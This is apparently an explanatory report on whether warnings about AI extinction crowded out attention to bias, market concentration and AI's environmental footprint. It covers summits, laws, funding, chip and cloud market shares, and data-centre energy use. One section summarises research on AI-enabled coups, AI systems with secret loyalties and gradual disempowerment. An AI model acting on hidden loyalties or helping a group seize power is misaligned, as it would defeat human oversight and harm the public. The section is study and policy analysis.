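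### Grunewald's five indicators

Erich Grunewald's 2023 study is still useful because he looked for signs that talk of extinction was a distraction, while most people on both sides had only asserted or denied it. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about extinction. He checked five indicators for the months after that spring's warnings.

His main evidence on policy was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a critic of extinction talk, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. This was good evidence at the time, but it is weaker now. President Trump revoked the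 order in January 2025, and most bills in Congress never become law.

Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" all rose after the warnings, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Because interest in AI was rising generally, Grunewald built a simple statistical model to separate the effect of existential risk from that trend. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero, though his figures also show a small fall for "AI ethics". The model works only if nothing else drove both kinds of search, which he admits is unrealistic. A lawsuit or a new product could easily have affected both.

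His count of Twitter followers is harder to interpret than he allows. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster during and after the wave of warnings. But they were prominent that spring partly because they were rebutting the warnings, so their new followers may have been interested in the dispute rather than the harms they wanted to discuss.

The grants are more persuasive. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. Foundations plan grants months ahead, as Grunewald notes, so these figures can rule out only a sudden collapse in funding.

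His fifth indicator was a comparison with environmentalism, where concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. He found no clear answer. Rich countries had already brought air pollution partly under control when they began to care about the climate, but they might have cleaned up the air faster without that concern.

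### Laws since 2023

American legislators have kept passing laws about present harms. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, most of them on subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI. Very few were aimed mainly at catastrophic risk, which includes existential risk but also disasters most people would survive. Congress's main AI-related law that year was the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

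This crude count gives a narrow rule about campaign deepfakes the same weight as a law that binds every large developer, and it can't show how many more laws on discrimination legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, legislators preoccupied with extinction would have passed a very different mix of laws.

The news from Washington in the spring of 2026 was similar. Transformer reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee had voted unanimously for the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using AI companions, and that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had introduced another child-safety bill, the CHATBOT Act. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an event on existential risk, but Republicans attacked it because two Chinese scientists joined by video. The White House did respond to dangerous capabilities. It asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model unusually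 good at finding security flaws, but the request was informal and had no law behind it.

Some observers feared the reverse, that a chatbot law would distract from existential risk. In the same issue, Veronica Irwin reported that sceptics saw the CHATBOT Act, with its many exemptions, as a gift to industry lobbyists. They thought companies would face no new rules if it failed, and that if it passed, politicians could say they had dealt with AI and leave cybersecurity, job losses and existential risk stuck in partisan deadlock. This claim is just as hard to prove as the smokescreen claim.

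The Trump administration relied on arguments other than extinction when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which targets discrimination by automated systems. Its lawyers argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and endangered America's position as the global leader in AI. Fear of losing to China is more likely to be crowding out rules on bias than fear of extinction is.

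### Where the money went

Philanthropists have pledged large sums to address AI's present harms since the warnings began. Grunewald recorded that ten American foundations promised more than $200 million in November 2023, without saying over what period. In October 2025 ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as democracy, education and labour. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, long the biggest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over the next five months.

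These figures can't be turned into a ratio. One is a coalition's five-year pledge, and another is a single round of grants from one funder. Philanthropic totals also exclude what companies spend on safety research, and some projects address both present harms and future risks. For example, a better method for finding out why a model gave a particular answer might help expose discrimination against job applicants or deception by a future system.

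Even perfect totals would not show how each donor would otherwise have spent the money. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good, and the funder's other large causes included malaria and farm animals. If it had never heard of AI risk, it would more likely have spent the money on those causes than on campaigns against facial recognition. But a young computer scientist who joins a well-funded safety laboratory might otherwise have studied biased algorithms, and grant totals would not capture that lost research time.

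Displacement is more likely to be found in government. Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce, which studied the most capable models, an initial £100 million in 2023. Talk of extinction plausibly helped create that budget, but it is much harder to tell whether the money would otherwise have gone to other work on AI or to something unrelated, such as roads.

### Three summits

Grunewald thought the best evidence for crowding out was the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government had announced that it would focus on misuse and loss of control. It said it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies were better placed to deal with them. One of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered society more broadly, including elections, bias and inequality. Participants in that session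 seem to have noticed that talk of existential risk got attention, and they described these problems as "an existential threat to democracy", according to the chairs' summaries (UK government, 2023).

Before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, Amnesty International and Mozilla, protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter, which called the summit a "closed door event" on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted it to deal with people fired by algorithm, discredited predictive policing, and the handful of companies gaining "even more power and influence". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported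 a similar complaint about the focus on frontier AI from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The passages that Cantwell-Corn quotes do not mention energy, water or the climate, so the environment was not a priority for the signatories either.

The later summits had different names. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The table compares the texts that governments endorsed. Its sources are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the joint statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*, and the New Delhi declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

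| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Market concentration | AI's environmental footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Prominent, including problems of control | Absent | Absent |
| Paris, 2025 | Hardly mentioned in a leaked draft | Something to avoid | Sustainability is a priority |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent, though wider access to AI resources is a theme | Growing demand for energy and natural resources |

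The Bletchley Declaration fits the smokescreen claim well. The 28 countries and the EU that signed it called bias and privacy "critically important", but they said nothing about who owned the technology and mentioned climate and clean energy only as areas where AI could help.

In Paris the priorities were nearly reversed. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, told the meeting that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few", according to the UN's text of his speech. This time the safety experts complained, calling the draft statement a "wasted opportunity" in Transformer's *Leaked*. Extinction lost its place at the top of the agenda in only 15 months, which suggests that the issue never had a very strong hold on governments.

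New Delhi fits the critics' argument least well, because both extinction and market concentration were missing from the text. If extinction talk had been keeping concentration off the agenda, concentration should have stayed on it once that talk had gone. The governments promised to make AI resources more affordable and welcomed "industry-led voluntary measures", but they did not say that a few companies had too much power. One possible reason is that an uncontroversial text is easier to get many countries to sign. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris, but in New Delhi both joined a list of 92 countries and organisations. Three summits with three different hosts can't prove this, but they do show that a government can ignore corporate power even when extinction is not on the agenda.

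### What the scientific reports cover

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific assessment, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known signatories of the extinction statement. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, covered topics that critics might expect it to neglect. It gave market concentration and the environment a section each, and the environment got about as many pages as loss of control. However, the summary of the section on concentration is mostly about fragility. Its main example is that if hospitals and banks all rely on the same few systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once. That danger is real but different from the one that critics of monopoly have in mind.

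Both sections were gone a year later, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, and a footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as topics the previous edition had also covered. This is a clear example of present harms losing space to frontier risks, and governments received this report at the New Delhi summit.

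Bengio and colleagues said they made the change to complement a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The 40-member panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, covered both of the missing subjects within five months. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the markets for foundation models, the large models behind most AI products, as tending towards oligopoly. The report's summary warns both that concentrated control of AI could undermine democratic accountability and that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Bengio said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests are largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI, in remarks published by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

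The panel gave the environment less prominence. It put the subject in a chapter with cyberattacks and loss of control. One of that chapter's key points covers energy, water, emissions and electronic waste, but the chapter's opening summary mentions none of them. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and will show whether the members think the subject deserves more space.

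## How concentrated is the AI industry, and has that been hidden?

The United Nations panel was describing foundation models when it wrote of oligopoly, meaning a market that a few sellers dominate. Foundation models are only one part of the AI supply chain. A chip company designs the processors. A cloud company fills data centres with them and rents out the computing power, or compute. A developer uses the compute to train and run a model, and it or another company turns the model into a product. Some of these markets are far more concentrated than others.

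### From chips to chatbots

Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, though estimates of its share depend on what they count. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) gives it around 80 percent of high-end chips for data centres. 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) gives it about 90 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says it supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. The total behind that lower share probably includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

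Nvidia's profits are better evidence of its power than any of these shares. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). 财联社 estimates that this margin is about 20 percentage points higher than its closest competitor's, and that Nvidia's top chips sell for around $30,000 each. Strong competition would normally push such a price down.

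Cloud computing is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon took 26 percent of it, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* reports that their combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent over the two years to late 2025. It has now fallen back to 61. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI, went from almost no share to 3 percent.

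But those figures include ordinary websites and databases. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

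The most detailed figures on models come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, whose *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at an annual rate of $177 billion, more than four times the market's size a year earlier. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the same research, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69 percent of that money, up from 50 percent. Anthropic now gets 55 percent of what businesses spend to connect their own software to language models (up from 40), OpenAI 31 percent (up from 27) and Google 9 percent (down from 21).

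Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its website congratulated the company on its share offering "from your partners", so its estimates need a second source. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports a survey that ranks the same companies very differently. Of 162 businesses that named a main platform for building AI agents in August, 33 percent named OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's. Menlo and the survey can both be right, because Menlo estimates spending while the survey counts customers, and a few heavy users can account for a lot of spending. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* also found that Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July 2026, although it charged more. The same three companies recur in these sources, but their order is uncertain.

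The same companies also sell many of the applications. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $77.3 billion a year on AI applications, including $34 billion on coding tools, which Anthropic and OpenAI both sell, and $25 billion on chatbots and office assistants. OpenAI has around one billion consumer users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). User counts are an imprecise measure of market share, because many people use several assistants and pay for none of them. Google and Microsoft can also reach people who weren't looking for an assistant by including one in a search engine, phone or word processor.

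### The concentration index

Competition agencies summarise figures like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly among a hundred companies scores 100. Squaring the shares gives the biggest companies most of the weight, so the leader in the example contributes more than half of the index with 40 percent of sales.

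Under the US merger guidelines of December 2023, which the Trump administration kept when it took office, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The previous threshold was 2,500. If a merger leaves a market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it harms competition unless the companies can show otherwise. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so a deal between the two smallest companies in the example would add 400 points.

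The table applies the formula to the shares above. Each result is a minimum, because it leaves out the smaller companies.

| What the shares measure | Companies counted | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips or AI computing power | Nvidia only | n/a | 3,600 to 8,100 |
| All cloud infrastructure | Five largest | 1,435 | 1,325 |
| Business spending on access to models | Three largest | 2,770 | 4,067 |
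| Main platform for building agents | Three largest | n/a | about 1,800 |

On these figures, chips are highly concentrated whichever estimate is used. Models are too if Menlo is roughly right about spending, but in the survey of agent platforms they are close to the threshold for high concentration. Cloud computing as a whole is below that threshold.

The index treats every company as independent, which is a major weakness here. Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. A deal between companies in different businesses also barely changes the index. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. The purchase would leave the index for chips unchanged because the two companies hardly compete, but it could give a dominant chip company influence over where developers find models.

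### Why a few companies dominate

Several forces would concentrate this industry even if no government had ever passed a safety rule.

The most basic is the cost of developing a model, which is about the same however many people use it. Suppose development costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. A company with 10 million customers has to collect $1,050 from each to break even in a year, while a company with 500 million needs only $70. Real costs are already on this scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Menlo estimates that the industry spends $102.5 billion a year on developing models. Much of the research spending goes on experiments rather than the final training run, so a newcomer has to budget for more than one big run.

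Chips are scarce as well as expensive. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, describes all three big clouds as short of capacity. In a shortage, customers who can sign large contracts years ahead tend to get served first. Nvidia's long relationship with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, secures it production capacity that a rival designer would struggle to find. Nvidia's customers also find it hard to leave, because most AI programmers use CUDA, its toolkit of ready-made software. Koh explains that a company that builds on CUDA would have to rework its code before switching to another firm's chips, even cheaper or faster ones.

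Data probably matters less than chips, because much of the text used in training is on the public web. But publishers increasingly charge for their archives, and a large developer can pay. A popular product also produces data that nobody else has, such as which suggestions programmers accepted or deleted.

Control over distribution has helped technology incumbents for decades. In September 2025, a US judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search barred the company from signing exclusive distribution deals for its search engine or its Gemini assistant. He evidently saw a risk that Google would extend its advantage in search to AI assistants.

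### The ties between cloud companies and developers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The cloud companies have also invested in the developers, and some compete with them.

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered companies to hand over documents about three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they got equity, rights to be consulted, a degree of control or exclusivity and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud services, so a large part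 of each investment came back to the investor as sales.

The FTC's staff worried about three effects. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, and they could make it expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic to move to another cloud. They also gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors could not see. In their report, the staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or recommend a remedy.

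Some of these ties have since loosened. Microsoft used to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now rents from several companies. SpaceX, which trains its own models, leases spare computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. These arrangements give developers more choice, but they also make companies competing for the same customers increasingly dependent on one another.

### Falling prices and a close race

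A market with few sellers can still be competitive, and there is good evidence that AI developers compete. Google's share of business spending on model access fell by more than half in a year, which could hardly have happened if customers were locked in. Epoch AI's estimates of compute at the end of 2025 also show five serious contenders. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and Musk's company 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

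Prices also suggest competition, at least among cheaper models. 岳 reports that the average price of open-weight models fell by about two-thirds in a year, to $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure usage), compared with about $0.70 for closed models. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed developer stopped improving its models, free ones would soon match them.

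Yet customers have not shifted their spending to open-weight models, whose share of the tokens American businesses used grew from 11 to 19 percent while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Businesses seem willing to pay several times as much for the most capable model, and few companies can make one. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts, which suggests that it expects customers to stay. But according to the same article, that hard line gave OpenAI an opening, so Anthropic's pricing power has limits.

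The critics' case is strongest for chips. Competition among AI developers does little to restrain Nvidia, because they all want its products and buy more as they compete harder. Its rivals are growing from a low base. AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, more than doubled its data-centre revenue, but only to $6.7 billion a quarter. Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to outsiders, and OpenAI is designing one with Broadcom. These efforts may eventually reduce Nvidia's margin, but they had not done so by the autumn of 2026.

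The critics are right that the AI industry is concentrated, but many of them focus on the wrong company. Any of the firms that warn about extinction could lose to its competitors. Nvidia has the most secure position in the industry, and its leaders were not among the prominent signatories of the 2023 statement.

### What competition agencies were doing

Competition agencies were quick to notice this concentration, which suggests that talk of extinction did not hide it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened a review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement. In June, the FTC's staff warned about control over chips, data and talent, and in September French investigators raided Nvidia's offices.

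Their interest grew over the next three years:

- In April 2024 the British authority described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies.
- In July 2024 it issued a joint statement on competition in AI with the European Commission, the FTC and the Justice Department.
- In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Meta was unfairly shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.
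- In October 2026 the Justice Department was asking whether the Hugging Face purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", as Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, recounts.

The Justice Department had already spent years investigating how Nvidia sells chips and whether it pressures buyers. Stan adds that officials were looking at a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired its top executives, perhaps to avoid the review that a purchase would have brought. Nvidia says that Hugging Face will stay open. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that developers would not need Nvidia's hardware to use the site. Regulators have to decide whether Nvidia would have a reason to break that promise.

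A critic can fairly reply that, despite the studies and statements, regulators have left the biggest partnerships in place. The British authority closed its inquiries into the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships because none met the legal test for a merger that it could investigate in full. The European Commission likewise concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI.

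Talk of extinction is a poor explanation for that, however. Merger law is concerned with changes of control, and the companies had structured their deals as minority investments and supply contracts. Politics also mattered. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to promote economic growth, replaced the authority's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. When reporters asked the Justice Department about Nvidia and Hugging Face, it said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's current term for AI. Officials who talk like that are more interested in winning a race than in preventing a catastrophe. Congress had also failed to pass its main bill against the power of large technology platforms by the end of 2022, before either open letter was published.

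The smokescreen claim is more plausible when applied to the general public. In the news coverage of AI harms that Allaham and colleagues counted, existential risk got more space than corporate power. But the count may have left out business stories about Nvidia's dominance because they didn't present it as a harm. Nvidia was by then among the most closely watched companies in the world, and its market power was well known, even if few journalists wrote about it as a danger.

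### Concentrated power as an existential risk

Some people who worry about existential risk see the concentration of power as one of its main causes. This is broader than market concentration because it includes political and military control, but large AI companies feature in both.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) made a version of the argument a year before the open letters. An existential risk factor, such as a war between great powers, makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The paper argued that AI could become such a factor by shifting power between states, companies and citizens, even if it never reached human-level intelligence. One of its examples is from 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news. Facebook responded by restricting news outlets on its site, and Google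 threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that can't impose an ordinary law on a technology company will find it hard to impose a safety rule in an emergency.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of a more dramatic danger, that AI could help one leader or a small group seize power. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, and enough refusals can stop it. Advanced AI could do those people's jobs and would not refuse unless someone designed it to. Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup easier: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems whose makers have given them secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup, such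 as hacking or weapons design. The leader could be a head of state or the head of an AI company. They recommend independent audits for secret loyalties, rules that stop AI from helping with a coup, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, argues that people might permanently lose control of their future without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, a state could raise most of its revenue from a few AI companies and would have one less reason to listen to voters. Those companies could then use their wealth to influence the law, which would let them replace more people, and each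 step could look like an ordinary business decision.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed similar issues in "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay of January 2026. Quartz lists its five kinds of risk: AI systems acting autonomously, misuse by individuals (especially in biology), misuse by states, economic disruption, and indirect effects on culture and psychology. Amodei pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks who would control it. He lists the Chinese government first among those who might abuse it, but he also includes democracies and AI companies, because the companies run the data centres and influence huge numbers of users every day.

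He also worries about extreme wealth. In a passage quoted by the blogger cyanbane, he says that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt they owed society something, and that people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". A month later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident".

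### Future dictators and present monopolists

Critics can reply, with good reason, that this work is about future dictators and does not address today's market power. Auditing a model for secret loyalties would not reduce Nvidia's margins or Google's control of distribution. Amodei's remedies, as Quartz describes them, are transparency laws, disclosures about how models behave, export controls on chips and gradual regulation. He also favours higher taxes on the very rich. None of these would block a merger or make a cloud company sell its stake in a developer, and export controls would limit competition from China. Quartz concludes that the essay may be sincere but "also reads as a positioning statement" for a company racing to sell the technology. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the remedies more valuable than the warnings.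 But an executive who criticises the concentration of power in general terms gives up very little unless he also supports a measure that would reduce his own power.

The reply is less fair to the researchers. Exclusive access to dangerous capabilities depends on how many companies can build the best models, which is a question about today's market. Australia's dispute with Facebook and Google was a case of present corporate power. Hadshar and Davidson have also argued against merging the leading Western AI projects into one, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power. Some people concerned about safety favour a merger as a way to avoid a race. Someone using extinction risk as cover for monopoly would be unlikely to oppose a merger that would create the largest one.

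The two groups want different things from regulators. Someone worried about coups might accept three large developers if each could check the others and outsiders could inspect them all. A campaigner against monopoly would object to the same three because they could still overcharge customers, underpay suppliers and lobby together. A few remedies would serve both purposes. For example, if regulators stopped a dominant chip company from deciding which developers get compute, they would protect competition now and make it harder for any one group to gain exclusive control of the most powerful systems later.

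## How large is AI's environmental footprint, and has that been hidden?

The computing power that makes large AI developers hard to challenge also uses a great deal of electricity. Researchers know roughly how much data centres use worldwide, but much less about individual companies and models, because the companies publish so little. This partly supports the charge of concealment, though the secrecy has causes that have little to do with extinction risk.

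### Electricity and emissions

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used estimates. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, April 2026) puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* in November raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that this projection belongs to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments follow roughly the policies they have adopted or announced.

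IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. Data centres therefore used about 1.7 percent and would use around 3 percent in 2030. They accounted for about a twelfth of the growth in world demand in 2025. Air conditioning is a larger source of growth over the next decade. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) reports that the IEA expects cooling to cause more than 40 percent of the growth in global energy demand by 2035.

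Not all of this is AI, because data centres also store photographs, stream films and run company payrolls. The IEA says that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025 and will triple by 2030. Consumption by all data centres rose by about 70 TWh in 2025, so unless ordinary data centres used less than the year before, AI-focused ones used at most about 210 TWh, or 44 percent of the total. Tech Jacks Solutions' *IEA* attributes to the agency a figure of 465 TWh for 2030, which would imply about 155 TWh in 2025, or roughly a third of the total. Even that only approximates AI's share, since some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

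In April the IEA expected carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes now, less than half a percent of the world's CO2 emissions from energy. In its November report, the agency expects a 70 percent rise by 2030, to about 300 million tonnes. It expects data centres' electricity use to double over the same period, which implies that emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by about 15 percent.

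A data centre's environmental footprint depends heavily on where it is. According to Kitson, the agency expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60 percent of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal will supply nearly half of the power for AI data centres in China, and renewables will supply around 70 percent of data centres' electricity in the European Union.

On these numbers AI is a minor cause of climate change, and critics who describe it as a leading one are wrong. But few other sources of emissions are growing so quickly, at a time when the world needs to cut emissions. Data centres' electricity demand is also concentrated in a few places. They used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office.

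### A one-gigawatt data centre

The largest AI data centres now need about a gigawatt of power, or a million kilowatts. Suppose that one of them runs at 80 percent of that load on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so it uses

1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 TWh.

If each kilowatt-hour causes 0.35 kilograms of CO2, close to the average that the IEA's figures imply for data centres worldwide, then the annual emissions are

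7 billion kWh × 0.35 kg = 2.45 billion kg, or about 2.5 million tonnes.

The result depends heavily on the electricity source. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which would make the total 2.8 million tonnes. With coal it would be between 6 and 7 million, and with wind, solar or nuclear power it would be close to zero.

金融界 reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as the United Kingdom's peak demand. If all of them ran like the data centre in the example, they would use 350 TWh a year and emit about 120 million tonnes. They probably won't, at least for some years, because developers cancel or delay many projects, and the IEA notes that operators often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first and install servers gradually.

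Some American developers are building gas plants beside their data centres instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA thinks that between 15 and 27 gigawatts of such plants may be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because an isolated site can't draw backup power from the grid, its owner has to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre needs. These plants could also keep burning gas for decades after the surrounding grid becomes cleaner.

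### From one query to the total

Public argument about AI and the environment often concerns the environmental impact of asking a chatbot a question. Google measured the energy use of its Gemini assistant and reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. Two months earlier, Sam Altman had written that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how OpenAI had calculated the figure.

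Both figures are small. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and at 0.34 watt-hours each they would use 0.31 TWh a year, less than a twentieth of what the one-gigawatt data centre uses. The IEA calculates that if people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would need less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres consume.

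Asking a chatbot for a recipe therefore uses too little energy to feel guilty about, but AI as a whole may still use a lot. Video generation, long chains of reasoning and autonomous agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. At a thousand times Google's median, one task would use 240 watt-hours, as much as a kettle boiling for seven minutes, and an agent may do many such tasks a day without anyone watching. Companies also use large amounts of power to train models and run experiments, which per-query figures don't include.

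The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. AI-focused data centres still used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, because people used AI more and for harder tasks. A company can therefore truthfully report a large efficiency gain in the same year that its electricity use rises.

### Water and air pollution

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but water use and air pollution are local problems. A data centre can cause one of these local problems without the other.

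Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which saves electricity but draws on the local water supply. This may hardly matter in a wet region, but in a dry one it can put the company in competition with farms and households. The best-documented dispute is in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google has several data centres. In 2021 the newspaper The Oregonian asked how much water they used. The city sued to withhold the records, arguing that they were a trade secret, and Google covered its legal costs. The city gave up in December 2022. The records showed that Google was taking more than a quarter of the city's water and its use had nearly tripled in five years.

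Air pollution became the main issue in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre called Colossus in 2024 and partly powered it with on-site gas turbines. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial images showing 35 turbines, at least 33 of them giving off heat. xAI had no air permits for the turbines and said temporary ones did not need them. The charity calculated that the turbines could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the site the city's largest industrial source.

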